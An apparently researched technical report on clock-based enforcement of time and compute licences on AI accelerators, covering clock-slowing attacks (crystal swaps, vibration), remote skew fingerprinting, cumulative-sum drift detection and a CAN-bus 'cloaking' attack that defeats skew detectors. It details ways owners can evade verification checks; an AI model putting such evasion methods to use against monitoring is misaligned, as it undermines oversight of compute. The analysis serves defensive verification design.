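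The attack is therefore most relevant to chips that use a ring oscillator as a clock. Petrie's security blocks also use ring oscillators, but to generate random nonces. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker biases one of them. An attacker would normally have to open the chip's package to get light to these circuits.

Voltage attacks tend to make a clock erratic. According to Nasrullah and Anwar, lowering a processor's supply voltage while the operating system updates its clock can cause errors in the calculation. An administrator can slow the clock more predictably through the processor's power-saving controls. If the software clock counts processor cycles and doesn't account for a change in frequency, it keeps converting cycles to seconds at the old rate, so halving the frequency halves the clock's speed. A counter that runs at a fixed rate regardless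 of the processor's frequency avoids this problem.

The most effective method is to replace the clock source. An article on the trade site Design & Reuse describes how a customer can do this to an electricity meter that charges different rates at different times of day. Swapping the crystal in the meter's real-time clock for a slower one makes the meter apply the wrong rates. On an AI accelerator, the owner could remove the crystal and connect a signal generator. A real-time clock that expects 32,768 Hz would run 10% slow if it received 29,491 Hz.

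How much the owner gains depends on what else uses that source. If it also drives the processor, slowing it by 10% slows computing by 10% too, so a thirty-day licence lasts 33.3 days but allows only 30 days' worth of work. If the licence clock has its own crystal, the owner can slow it without losing computing speed, but the chip can detect the change by comparing its clocks. Slowing all the clocks together would pass that comparison but would also slow computing.

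### Slowing a clock with vibration

In *TimeTravel*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) changed the rate of real-time clocks without touching their circuits. They attached a small vibrating disc (a transducer) to the surface the device stood on. The disc vibrated at 32,768 Hz, the frequency of the clock's quartz crystal. The vibration travelled through the surface into the circuit board and shook the crystal. Because quartz is piezoelectric, the shaking produced an extra voltage, which combined with the clock's normal signal.

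The effect depends on the timing of the two signals. If they are half a cycle apart, they partly cancel, and the clock stops because the combined signal is too weak for the counter to register. The clock resumed normally when the researchers turned off the vibration. By switching it on and off, they could slow a clock by a chosen amount.

To speed up a clock, they sent short bursts that each moved the signal slightly ahead in its cycle. If each burst advances the signal by an angle Δ, it adds Δ/2π of a cycle, so gaining n extra cycles takes

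2πn/Δ bursts

Gaining one second means adding 32,768 cycles. If each burst advances the phase by Δ = π/2, or a quarter of a cycle, that takes 131,072 bursts. A magnetic probe under the device measured the crystal's signal so that the bursts came at the right moments.

The researchers tested four simple clock modules and five development boards in runs of about 30 seconds. They made the clock lose 25 seconds in some runs and gain 45 in others. If an attacker could sustain the slower rate, a thirty-day licence would last 180 days, but the runs were far too short to show whether that is possible.

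The maximum accuracy of 93% given in the abstract is the highest success rate for shifting a clock by a chosen amount, and it comes from making one development board lose 5 seconds. Across all nine boards and all the chosen shifts, success rates ranged from 78% to 93%.

The 2024 version also reports tests on seven commercial devices: six blood-pressure monitors and a card terminal. Liu and colleagues (2025) report only two devices in the version published at the USENIX Security conference, and their conference slides show one monitor and one terminal. In the 2024 tests, a volunteer's blood-pressure reading of 122/74 fell to 101/57 with one vibration setting and rose to 158/105 with another. The card terminal recorded the same time for two transactions made a few seconds apart.

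The bursts in the speeding-up attack lasted about 9 microseconds, less than a third of the crystal's 30.5-microsecond cycle. This is surprising because a watch crystal normally takes many cycles to change its motion, which makes it a stable clock. Stopping or slowing a clock with a steady vibration is easier to explain. Another laboratory should repeat the speeding-up part of the experiment before a chip designer relies on the figures.

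For the main tests, the transducer was 20 cm from the crystal on a plastic plate 5 mm thick. The probe had to be close, and at 7 cm the average success rate was only 46%. An accelerator's owner could get as close as necessary, but could also replace the crystal. Vibration, unlike replacement, would leave no altered parts for a later inspection to find. None of the tested devices was a server or an accelerator, and vibration from fans and pumps in a data centre might affect the result.

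The attack threatens calendar licences more than cycle budgets because it works on the slow crystals in real-time clocks. Liu and colleagues consider a 25 MHz crystal very unlikely to be vulnerable, since vibrations at that frequency fade within millimetres in most solids. They suggest using such a crystal to generate the real-time clock's 32,768 Hz signal, with a circuit that multiplies 25 MHz by 36 and divides the result by 27,465.82. This would probably use more battery power while the machine is off. They also suggest covering the clock circuit with material that absorbs vibration.

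### What outside time can expose

A clock that runs 10% slow stretches a thirty-day licence to 30/0.9 = 33.3 days. It also falls 2.4 hours further behind each day, which is obvious to anyone who can compare it with the correct time. Even Roughtime, which is accurate to a few seconds, is enough to detect the slowdown, because the clock loses 6 seconds every minute.

Smaller gains are visible too. To gain G extra hours on a licence of L hours, the owner needs an average skew of

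−G/(L + G)

To gain one extra hour on a thirty-day licence, the owner would have to slow the clock by 1/721, or about 1,390 ppm, which is two minutes a day. A limit of 200 ppm would allow for the manufacturing error of an ordinary watch crystal and the effect of an 85 °C enclosure. If a verifier enforced this limit throughout the licence, the owner could gain at most nine minutes. The limit works equally well whether the owner changed the clock with software, a new crystal or vibration.

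The verifier needs frequent, genuine readings from the clock that controls the licence. Suppose a licence ends on Wednesday and the verifier checks the clock against trusted time on Monday and Friday. The owner can slow the clock after Monday's check, use the chip on Thursday and move the clock forward before Friday's check. Both readings will be correct. If the chip never has to contact anyone, the owner can avoid the checks by keeping it offline.

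An owner can leave the calendar clock correct and still use stockpiled cycle licences, disable the mechanism that halts the chip, or load old firmware that does not check licences. Comparing a cycle meter with outside time is also a weak check. A 1.5 GHz chip can complete at most 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cycles in a day, so a higher count must be false, but a lower count could mean that the chip was idle or slowed down, or that the owner had tampered with the meter.

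## Measuring a device's clock skew from a distance

Almost any source of correct time is enough to detect a clock that runs 1,000 ppm slow. Telling one ordinary crystal from another is harder, because their rates differ by only tens of ppm and the readings reach the observer after varying delays. Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005), in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting*, showed that this can be done over the internet without the device's cooperation. They worked with desktop computers and laptops, and later researchers used related methods to identify cloud servers. None of these studies measured AI accelerators.

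### Collecting the timestamps

The observer needs a series of readings from a clock on the device. Kohno and colleagues took most of theirs from TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. A TCP packet can include a timestamp, which the two computers use to manage the speed of their connection. The timestamp comes from a counter that advances between 1 and 1,000 times a second, depending on the operating system, and usually restarts from zero when the machine boots.

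Anyone on the network path can copy these timestamps without sending anything, so the device cannot detect the measurement. A website can collect them from its visitors and keep connections open to get more. Windows 2000 and XP normally left timestamps out of the connections they started, but began including them if the other computer broke the protocol's rules by putting a timestamp in its reply.

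An observer can also ask for the time directly with ICMP, a protocol for network diagnostics. Many computers of that period answered such requests with their system clock's reading, in milliseconds since midnight.

### Fitting a line to the offsets

Let tᵢ be the observer's time when packet i arrives, and Tᵢ the timestamp in that packet. For each packet, the observer calculates:

- the time elapsed on the observer's clock: xᵢ = tᵢ − t₁
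- the time elapsed on the device's clock: wᵢ = (Tᵢ − T₁) / F, where F is the counter's nominal frequency
- the difference between them: yᵢ = wᵢ − xᵢ

The observer then plots y against x. If every packet took equally long to arrive, the points would lie on a straight line (apart from rounding), and its slope would be the skew. In this example, the counter runs at a nominal 100 Hz and is 50 ppm fast:

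| Extra delay (unknown to the observer) | Observer's elapsed time x | Counter's advance | Device's elapsed time w | Difference y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 s | 0 | 0 s | 0 ms |
| 40 ms | 1,200.04 s | 120,006 | 1,200.06 s | 20 ms |
| 0 ms | 2,400.00 s | 240,012 | 2,400.12 s | 120 ms |
| 30 ms | 3,600.03 s | 360,018 | 3,600.18 s | 150 ms |

An extra delay makes x larger and y smaller, so it always moves a point down. The packets with the least delay therefore lie along the top edge of the plot, and the observer looks for the line that follows this edge. The line αx + β has to be on or above every point:

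αxᵢ + β ≥ yᵢ for every i

Many lines satisfy this, including some far above all the points. The observer picks the one with the smallest average vertical gap to the points:

minimise (1/N) Σ (αxᵢ + β − yᵢ)

This is a linear programming problem because the conditions and the quantity to minimise are linear in the unknowns α and β. The slope α is the estimated skew. In the example, the best line passes through the first and third points and gives the correct skew of 50 ppm.

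An ordinary regression line runs through the middle of the points, so it gives only 46 ppm here. Its slope becomes inaccurate whenever the average delay changes during the measurement. If growing traffic steadily raises the average delay by 10 milliseconds over an hour, the slope is wrong by 2.8 ppm. The bounding line is hardly affected as long as a few packets still get through quickly. It also has a statistical justification, because it makes the observed readings most probable if the extra delays are independent and exponentially distributed, so that longer delays become steadily rarer.

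Kohno and colleagues borrowed this technique from *Estimation and Removal of Clock Skew from Network Delay Measurements* (Moon, Skelly and Towsley, 1998), which treats skew as an error to remove when measuring network delay. A patent, *Clock skew estimation and removal*, describes an algorithm for the same task. Its computing time grows linearly with the number of packets, and its margin of error doesn't depend on the size of the skew.

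### Stability and spread on real computers

An observer can identify a machine by its skew only if the skew stays the same over time and differs from other machines' skews. Kohno and colleagues tested both conditions in a university computer room with 69 seemingly identical Windows PCs. For 38 days, a computer half a millisecond away on the network opened short connections to each PC at random intervals of up to five minutes and received about 48 timestamps an hour from each.

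The machines' skews ranged from about −6 to +49 ppm. A machine's highest and lowest daily estimates differed by 0.71 ppm on average, and by 5.3 ppm for the least stable machine. Estimates from 12-hour periods varied more, by 2.3 ppm on average.

These figures explain why the researchers could easily tell some machines apart but not others. If 69 skews were spread evenly over 55 ppm, neighbouring ones would be 0.8 ppm apart, about as much as a single machine's skew typically varies.

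The observer's location made little difference to the skew estimates. Kohno and colleagues measured one laptop from July to October on both coasts of the United States, over cable, wireless and dial-up connections. All the estimates were within 0.67 ppm of each other, although some sessions used only one packet a minute for three hours. In another experiment, observers in North America, Europe and Asia measured the same machine simultaneously. Their estimates agreed to within 0.56 ppm, except for one from an observer in India with a round-trip time of over 300 milliseconds, which was more than 1 ppm away from the others.

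### How many machines share a skew

Kohno and colleagues used two hours of traffic from a major internet link to estimate how much a computer's clock skew helps identify it. They sorted the computers by skew into groups 1 ppm wide and calculated the entropy of the distribution, which measures how much information knowing a computer's group provides. They concluded that a passive observer could learn at least six bits.

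Six bits is enough to distinguish 2⁶ = 64 equally common groups, so on a network of 6,400 machines, the skew would leave about 100 candidates. But real skews cluster around certain values, so if the entropy is exactly six bits, the chance that two random machines fall into the same group is at least 1 in 64 and probably higher.

A later study, *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* (Polčák and Franková, 2014), found much more clustering. Polčák and Franková monitored TCP timestamps on the link between their faculty and the rest of their university in Brno. On one working afternoon they saw 646 computers, and 223 of them (34.5%) had a skew within 1 ppm of zero. Two random computers had about a 12% chance of both being in that group. Most of the other skews were between −50 and +100 ppm, with many close to zero.

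Polčák and Franková attribute the large group to software that corrects clocks over the network. They also point out that manufacturers try to make clocks accurate, which pushes all skews towards zero. Their figures mainly describe systems other than Windows, because they left out Windows computers, which still did not send TCP timestamps by default.

### Identifying cloud servers

Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, identified servers in Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on shared machines. Customers cannot see which server their program is on, but an attacker who wants to spy on another customer through shared hardware needs to know, because the attack works only if both programs are on the same server. The researchers' programs read the server's timestamp counter directly, so network delay did not affect the readings.

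The counter starts from zero when the server boots, so a program can work out when that happened:

boot time = current time − count / nominal frequency

Programs on the same server should calculate the same boot time, and two servers rarely boot within the same second. The researchers therefore identified each server by its boot time, rounded to the second, and its processor model. They ran 15 tests of 800 program instances each. To check the results, they had instances that appeared to share a server use the random number generator heavily at the same time, and looked for signs of interference. The method identified shared servers perfectly in 14 tests and almost perfectly in the other.

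The calculated boot time also reveals the counter's skew, because the program divides by the nominal frequency instead of the true one. If the counter is 5 ppm fast, the boot time appears to move 0.43 seconds earlier every day. Zhao and colleagues recorded this movement in 212 series lasting between a day and a week. The movement was almost perfectly linear in every series, with a correlation of at least 0.9997, so the servers' skews were nearly constant over those periods.

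The servers' skews were also small. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the rounded boot times would change within two days. A skew above 5.8 ppm in either direction would shift a server's boot time by a full second in that period, changing its rounded value. At least nine in ten servers must therefore have had smaller skews, a much narrower range than the 69 PCs had.

Some Cloud Run programs run in virtual machines, where the hypervisor subtracts a starting value from the counter. A program can then use the counter to calculate only when its virtual machine started, but the counter still runs at the server's rate. The server's operating system measures that rate once at boot and passes it to the virtual machine, rounded to 1 kHz. For a 2 GHz counter, the rounding gives a resolution of 0.5 ppm.

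On average, two servers shared each rounded frequency. Two programs that reported the same frequency were on the same server only 48% of the time. Programs on the same server received the same stored value, so a mismatch showed that two programs were on different servers, unless a server had rebooted and measured its counter again between the two readings.

*Not So Secure TSC* (Juffinger, Neela and Gruss) showed that AMD's Secure TSC makes a server's boot time visible again. A protected virtual machine can read the offset and scale that the processor applies to its counter, and so calculate how long the server has been on. The researchers tested 16 virtual machines on one server and, allowing differences of up to 0.13 seconds, correctly identified all of them as sharing it.

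They estimate that if 10,000 servers started at random times over a year, about 0.4 pairs would have start times that close by chance, and with 50,000 servers, about ten pairs would. Time since boot is therefore far more distinctive than skew, but it identifies a server only until the next restart.

### How precise the estimate can be

A formula for ordinary regression gives an idea of the best possible precision. Suppose the observer takes N evenly spaced readings over a time T, and each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. The standard deviation of the fitted slope is then

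σ / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the reading times. Times spread evenly over an interval T have a variance of T²/12, so the sum is about NT²/12. Substituting this gives

σ√12 / (T√N)

Taking one reading a minute for a day, with errors of 1 millisecond, gives σ = 0.001 s, T = 86,400 s and N = 1,440. The standard error of the skew estimate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.001 ppm. Taking readings at the same rate for only an hour raises it to 0.12 ppm.

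At a fixed rate of readings, doubling the duration also doubles N, so it reduces the error by a factor of 2.8. Taking twice as many readings in the same time reduces it by a factor of only 1.4. Polčák and Franková found the same pattern in practice when they kept different fractions of the packets from one recording, leaving gaps of 1 to 60 seconds. Estimates with gaps of up to 10 seconds came within 1 ppm of the final value after about two minutes, and those with longer gaps needed only four to six minutes. Having many packets doesn't help if they arrive too close together. A fast connection can deliver 70 packets in less than a millisecond, but a clock that is 100 ppm fast gains only 86 nanoseconds in that time.

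The formula assumes that errors are independent and symmetric, but network delays are neither. A packet can arrive much later than usual but never sooner than the minimum travel time allows. A busy link slows many packets in a row, so a thousand readings may contain only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. Routes also change. If a new route adds 5 milliseconds to every packet's delay from the middle of the day onwards, the regression slope is wrong by 0.087 ppm, about eighty times the error the formula predicts. The new route also affects the bounding line, because even the fastest packets now arrive later.

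Actual results are therefore much worse than 0.001 ppm. For a three-hour session with one reading a minute and 1-millisecond errors, the formula gives 0.024 ppm, but Kohno and colleagues' estimates for the laptop varied by up to 0.67 ppm. Some of that variation may be real, because temperature and ageing change a crystal's rate.

### Signed, corrected and randomised readings

TCP timestamps are not signed, so anyone who controls the device or the network path can change them. If the device signs a clock reading together with a nonce, each exchange limits the offset to a range as wide as the round trip. If the skew is constant, the offset plotted against time is a straight line that passes through every such range, and its slope is the skew. Two exchanges a day apart, with round trips of 80 milliseconds, determine the skew to within 0.93 ppm, however the owner divides the delay between the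 two directions.

Even coarse signed readings can be useful if there are enough of them. Rounding to whole seconds, as the IETF's token format does, causes an error with a standard deviation of 0.29 seconds. With one reading a minute for a day, the formula gives a precision of about 0.3 ppm. The verifier would have to request the readings at irregular moments to keep the rounding errors independent.

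The signing key already identifies the chip, so the verifier can instead use the skew to check whether the same oscillator still drives the clock. If replacement oscillators were spread evenly over the 55 ppm range of the 69 PCs, about 1 in 28 would be within 1 ppm of the original. An owner with hundreds of spare oscillators could probably find a match, and an owner who can alter the clock itself doesn't need a matching oscillator.

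Software that corrects the clock before reporting it can remove the skew almost completely. Kohno and colleagues measured a laptop's skew under Linux as −58.2 ppm through both TCP and ICMP. When they turned on network time correction, the ICMP estimate changed to −0.1 ppm, but the TCP estimate stayed the same because Linux did not yet correct the TCP timestamp counter. Newer versions correct it too. Polčák and Franková recorded a Linux computer whose TCP timestamps ran at −354 ppm normally and at about +146 ppm during an hourly correction. An observer who fits one line to such a series gets a rate that the clock never had. Here too, the verifier needs the uncorrected counter readings.

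The effect of randomised timestamps depends on how the software produces them:

- Independent noise added to each reading mostly averages out. Noise of 100 milliseconds would still allow a precision of about 0.1 ppm after a day of readings, one a minute.
- A random starting value for each connection leaves the slope visible within a connection, but the observer cannot easily join short connections together.
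- A random multiplier chosen at boot, which Kohno and colleagues suggest as a defence, gives the machine a new apparent skew after every restart.
- Encrypted timestamps, another of their suggestions, hide the clock from everyone without the key.

If a device sends packets on a regular schedule, their arrival times may reveal its clock skew even when its timestamps are hidden. Kohno and colleagues measured the packet arrival times of one computer that sent packets regularly and found a frequency of 25.00439 Hz where they expected 25 Hz. This implies a skew of 175.6 ppm, close to the 175.2 ppm measured from the computer's timestamps.

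Cloud providers can mask the value and rate of the timestamp counter with the processor's offset and scaling settings, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. For protected virtual machines, Juffinger and colleagues propose that AMD hide the offset and that hypervisors give each virtual machine a random frequency. Both defences protect customers from each other, but they would also prevent a verifier from recognising the server by its clock.

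### Excluding an identity and proving one

A matching skew is weak evidence of identity because other machines may have the same one. If 1 in 64 machines matches by chance, a network of 1,000 machines contains about 16 matches besides the right one. A clear mismatch is stronger evidence of a different clock. If a machine's skew has stayed within 1 ppm for months and a new series of readings differs by 20 ppm, it probably comes from another clock. Kohno and colleagues therefore expected that, in forensics, their method would be most useful for arguing that a device was not involved in an event.

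One of their experiments suggests that small mismatches are less reliable. They recorded traffic on the same internet link twice, eight days apart, and hid the addresses in the earlier recording. They tried to recover the addresses by pairing computers whose time since boot had grown by eight days. This gave 4,613 pairs, of which 58% were correct. Next, they discarded pairs whose skews differed by more than 3 ppm and used the skews to calculate the time since boot more accurately. Of the remaining 2,170 pairs, 88% were correct.

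The changes reduced wrong pairs from 1,953 to 268, but they also reduced correct pairs from 2,660 to 1,902. The new calculation of time since boot may explain some of that loss. Even so, two hours of ordinary traffic are too little to rule out a machine because its clock skew differs by a few ppm.

Larger mismatches can also have innocent causes. The laptop that ran at −58 ppm under Linux ran at about −85 ppm under Windows, and under Windows its skew changed again on battery power. An observer who did not know the operating system had changed would have concluded that it was a different computer. To rule out an identity, a verifier therefore has to compare readings of the same clock under the same software.

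Skew is also reliable evidence only if the owner cannot interfere with the clock. Polčák and Franková call the absence of a known skew from a network only "a weak proof" that the computer is absent, and only if its user cannot change the clock. An accelerator's owner may be able to change it, and could then make an unchanged chip look like a different one, or a different chip look like the original. Skew is still safer for ruling out an identity than for proving one, because a match is ambiguous even when nobody has interfered.

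## Detecting a change in skew, and forging a steady one

A verifier can check whether a chip still runs on the same oscillator by comparing the chip's current skew with its past skew. No clock's rate stays exactly constant, so the verifier needs to know how large a change is normal. The verifier also has to consider whether the owner could imitate the old skew after changing the hardware.

### How much a healthy clock's rate changes

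Operators of large computer systems tend to assume worst-case clock skew. *Graham* (Najafi and Wei, 2022) reports that Google's Spanner database allows for a skew of up to 200 ppm, or about 17 seconds a day. This allowance covers a clock's fixed manufacturing error as well as any later change. It is too wide to use as an alarm limit, because an owner could replace one ordinary crystal with another and stay within it.

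Najafi and Wei wrote Graham, a program that keeps a server's clock accurate when the server loses contact with its time source. From the datasheets of oscillators used in servers, they collected typical sizes for each cause of error:

| Cause | Typical effect on the rate |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing tolerance | ±50 ppm, fixed |
| Temperature between 25 and 40 °C | ±15 ppm |
| Ageing | ±5 ppm a year |
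| Supply voltage within 2% of 3.3 V | ±0.1 ppm |
| Circuit capacitance within 10% of its nominal value | ±0.1 ppm |

The largest error is constant, so a verifier can learn it from a few weeks of readings. Most of the remaining variation comes from temperature. Najafi and Wei estimate that overheating from 60 to 80 °C changes a server's clock rate by about 20 ppm.

The changes were much smaller in ordinary conditions. Najafi and Wei compared a computer's clock with the pulses of a satellite receiver and found that the clock's rate changed by about 0.5 ppm per hour, probably because the room was warming up. At first they had seen apparent changes of up to 10 ppm within a second, because the processor went into a power-saving state when idle and then took a variable time to wake up and record the next pulse. A verifier who reads a clock through ordinary software could mistake such a delay for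 tampering.

Ageing changed the rate even more slowly. When the researchers repeated a test after seven months, the rate had shifted by about 1 ppm, or 0.005 ppm a day.

Graham corrects for temperature with a cubic curve, which suits the AT-cut crystals in most computers:

Δs = k₀ + k₁T + k₂T² + k₃T³

The program estimates the four coefficients from the machine's own temperature sensors and comparisons with a time server. Over a home broadband connection, it took two days to learn a curve that was within 0.5 ppm of one learned from satellite pulses. Each machine needs its own curve, because even devices of the same model responded differently to heat.

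With the correction, a server's clock stayed within about 0.1 ppm of the right rate while the air around it warmed up, and within 0.2 ppm in all the tests under heavy computing load. A desktop computer's clock was off by 0.5 ppm when the computer became hotter than it had been while Graham was learning the curve. The most useful sensor in the server was on a memory module, although the researchers had expected the one near the chipset to work best.

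Najafi and Wei tested a server, a desktop and two models of Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. They did not test a GPU or any other AI accelerator, whose oscillator may be on a separate board that heats up differently.

Newer systems don't necessarily have steadier crystals. *bittide* (2025) describes a system that keeps networked machines in step by adjusting their clock frequencies. Its oscillators have no temperature compensation, and their specification allows an initial error of ±8 ppm and a change of ±88 ppm between −40 and 125 °C. The hardware can adjust the frequency every microsecond, so a change in skew on a machine like this may come from the control system rather than the crystal.

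### The cumulative-sum test

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a day's skew estimate is too far from the chip's usual value. It is poor at detecting a small, persistent change because it treats each day separately. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test instead adds up the deviations across days.

Suppose earlier readings of a chip gave an average skew μ, with a standard deviation σ between daily estimates. The verifier converts each new estimate sₖ into a number of standard deviations, zₖ = (sₖ − μ)/σ, and updates two sums that both start at zero:

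- Uₖ = max(0, Uₖ₋₁ + zₖ − κ)
- Lₖ = max(0, Lₖ₋₁ − zₖ − κ)

U grows if the clock has sped up, and L grows if it has slowed down. Subtracting the allowance κ each day keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The verifier raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold Γ.

If a chip has σ = 0.2 ppm and the test uses κ = 0.5 and Γ = 5, a rise in skew of 0.4 ppm, or two standard deviations, makes U grow by 1.5 a day on average. Starting from zero and growing at that rate, U reaches 6 on the fourth day, which is above Γ and triggers the alarm. A test that looked at each day separately, with a limit of three standard deviations, would detect this change on only about one day in six.

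A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays the real ones. If the daily errors are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation for the average number of days before one of the sums crosses the threshold is

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where b = Γ + 1.166 and Δ is the true change, in standard deviations, minus κ. When nothing has changed, either sum can cross by chance, which halves the time to a false alarm. For κ = 0.5, the results are:

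| Threshold Γ | Average time between false alarms for one chip | False alarms a day among 10,000 chips | Average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 169 days | 59 | 8.3 days |
| 5 | 469 days | 21 | 10.3 days |
| 5.75 | 1,000 days | 10 | 11.8 days |
| 8 | 9,600 days | 1 | 16.3 days |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms more than fifty times rarer. A verifier who can wait two weeks for an answer should therefore set the threshold high.

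### False alarms across a fleet

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still be unmanageable for a large fleet. If a verifier tests 10,000 chips every day and each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the verifier gets

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a day

or 3,650 a year. If owners replace one oscillator a year and the test detects it, only one alarm in 3,651 is real. The verifier can't send an inspector each time, so an alarm can only be a reason to look more closely.

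Requiring alarms on two days in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors on different days were independent. A hot spell can last a week, so a chip that causes a false alarm on Monday is more likely than others to cause one on Tuesday. With independent errors, the fleet would produce only 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01 double alarms a day, or one every hundred days.

A temperature change can also set off many alarms at once. Najafi and Wei give a typical sensitivity of 1 ppm per °C. If a cooling fault warms a room by 3 °C, every clock in it may shift by about 3 ppm, which is fifteen standard deviations for chips whose skew has a standard deviation of 0.2 ppm.

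Modelling temperature removes most of this shift and also reduces the everyday variation. If the verifier tests each daily estimate on its own, a limit of 3.29 standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the model cuts the standard deviation by a quarter, the same limit in ppm equals 4.39 of the new standard deviations, and ten false alarms a day fall to about one every nine days. Real clocks probably produce large errors more often than the normal distribution predicts, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

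The temperature readings need as much protection as the clock. An owner who has replaced an oscillator could otherwise report a false temperature that explains the new skew.

The verifier can compare chips in the same rack without temperature readings. It calculates how much each chip's skew has changed since the day before and subtracts the median change for the rack. If most chips have slowed by 3 ppm and one has slowed by 8 ppm, that chip differs from the median by 5 ppm. The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of temperature because the crystals respond differently to heat. It also hides any change that the owner makes to all the chips together, so the verifier should keep a record of the median too.

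Crystals age, so the verifier has to keep updating the expected skew. If the expected value can move by 0.1 ppm a day, an owner who controls the clock's rate could shift the skew by 20 ppm in 200 days without causing an alarm. At the 0.005 ppm a day that Najafi and Wei's ageing test suggests, the same shift would take 11 years. The verifier should therefore not let the expected value move much faster than a crystal ages.

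### Recognising the control units in a car

Researchers have tested this kind of detection most thoroughly in cars, where they also built attacks to defeat it. A car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that operate parts such as the brakes, engine and steering. Most communicate over a shared network, the Controller Area Network (CAN), and every unit on it receives every message. A message has an identifier that shows what it is about, but no sender's address, signature or timestamp. It carries at most eight bytes of data, which leaves little room for a code to authenticate it.

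In a masquerade attack, an attacker who controls one unit impersonates another by silencing it and sending its messages at the same frequency. *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (Cho and Shin, 2016) cites researchers who remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee's brakes. When they added false messages to the real ones, the collision-prevention system they were using switched off, but it stayed on when they used a masquerade attack.

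Cho and Shin's detector looks for the change of clock that comes with a change of sender. Most CAN messages are periodic, so a unit with a fast clock sends them slightly too often. The detector handles each identifier separately and works in five steps:

1. It records the arrival times a₁ to a₂₀ of a batch of 20 messages.
2. It predicts each arrival from the first one and the average interval in the previous batch, and calculates the average difference O between the actual and predicted times.
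3. It adds the absolute value of O to a running total, the accumulated offset.
4. It fits a straight line to the accumulated offset over time and treats the slope as the sender's skew.
5. It applies a cumulative-sum test to the gap between each new point and the line, with κ = 5 and Γ = 5.

The detector updates its mean and standard deviation only with errors of less than three standard deviations, to keep an attack from distorting its estimate of normal variation.

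Cho and Shin estimated the clock skews of four control units in a 2013 Honda Accord at 78, 96, 200 and 266 ppm. They then used half an hour of the car's traffic, about 2.25 million messages, to construct four sets of 300 attacks. The hardest to detect was a masquerade in which the impostor took over exactly on time. The detector caught all 300 of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.055%, and 97% of them at lower false-alarm rates. If the rate applies to each batch of 20 messages, 0.055% would mean about 60 false alarms in that half hour, far too many for a driver.

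A second check removed the false alarms in this experiment. Two messages that a unit sends one after the other tend to be early or late together, so their average offsets are correlated. In the Honda, the correlation was 0.92 for one pair from the same unit and 0.003 for a pair from different units. The check can also distinguish units whose skews are almost equal. Two units in a Toyota Camry had skews within about 3% of each other, but the correlation between their messages was 0.03.

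No impostor in these masquerade tests tried to copy its victim's timing. For the Honda, Cho and Shin programmed the receiver to treat one real unit's messages as another's. They did consider an attacker who heats or cools a control unit until its skew matches the victim's, and expected the correlation check to detect the attack.

### The cloaking attack

Sagong, Ying and colleagues (2017), in *Cloaking the Clock*, showed that an impostor can forge a steady skew by changing when it sends messages, without changing its clock.

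Suppose the victim's clock has skew S_B and the victim sends a message every T seconds by that clock. The true interval is T/(1 + S_B). The impostor's clock has skew S_A, so the impostor measures the interval as

T(1 + S_A)/(1 + S_B)

If the impostor then sends its own messages at the interval it measured, other units receive them exactly as often as they received the victim's. Compared with the nominal period T, the impostor has added a delay of

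T(S_A − S_B)/(1 + S_B)

The impostor doesn't need to know either skew, because its measurement already includes both.

Sagong and colleagues first tried this on a small network of three circuit boards. The victim sent a message every 100 milliseconds and appeared to have a skew of −119 ppm, while the impostor's was 275 ppm. The formula gives a delay of about 39 microseconds. The impostor measured the victim's interval as 100,040 microseconds, so it added a delay of 40 microseconds. A detector that immediately detected an ordinary masquerade missed this one.

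They repeated the attack on a converted Chevrolet Camaro, parked with all its control units running. Neither Cho and Shin's detector nor an improved version detected the impostor in any of the 100 simulated attacks on each network.

The correlation check was harder to defeat. To pass it, the impostor waited for a message that the victim normally sent just before the target message, then transmitted immediately. With the strictest setting that caused no false alarms on the Camaro, the attack succeeded 89% of the time against the original detector and 80% against the improved one. The impostor was an inexpensive Raspberry Pi connected through the car's diagnostic port, and Sagong and colleagues expect a unit built into the car to do better. For safety, they left the real sender running and gave the false messages a different identifier.

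The check is also limited because it needs two closely related messages. In the Camaro, 81% of message pairs from the same control unit had a correlation below 0.6. Only five pairs exceeded 0.9 in both detectors, and the car always sent the two messages in each of those pairs consecutively.

### What the detector had been measuring

Sagong and colleagues also found a flaw in the original skew estimates, which changed with the number of messages in each batch even though a clock's actual skew does not. For one message in the Camry data, the estimated skew was about 273 ppm with batches of 20 messages but 151 ppm with batches of 30.

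The flaw comes from the second and third steps of the method. The detector compares each batch with the average interval of the batch before, so a constant skew mostly cancels out and random variation in the arrival times remains. The detector then adds up the absolute values of this variation, so the total always rises, at a rate that depends on how irregularly the messages arrive. It may therefore have recognised control units partly by this irregularity instead of by their clocks.

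The improved version compares each interval with the nominal period and keeps the sign of the result, so that random errors can cancel. When the researchers varied the batch size between 20 and 100, its estimates for that Camry message had a standard deviation of 0.4 ppm, compared with 92 ppm for the original. The improved estimates suggest that four messages that Cho and Shin attributed to two control units came from one.

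The two versions also differed in how closely an impostor had to match the victim. On the Camaro, the correct adjustment was −29 microseconds per message. The original detector missed every attack with an adjustment between −1,029 and +1,021 microseconds. Zero is within that range, so an impostor that made no adjustment would also have gone undetected. Sagong and colleagues had raised κ from 5 to 8 to avoid false alarms in the Camaro's heavy traffic, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Cho and Shin's results on the Honda.

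An impostor could almost always evade the improved detector for 40 seconds if its adjustment was within a range 10.5 microseconds wide. For a two-minute attack, the range shrank to 3 microseconds, or 30 ppm. Longer observation narrows the range, but it also gives a patient impostor more time to measure the victim's interval before the attack.

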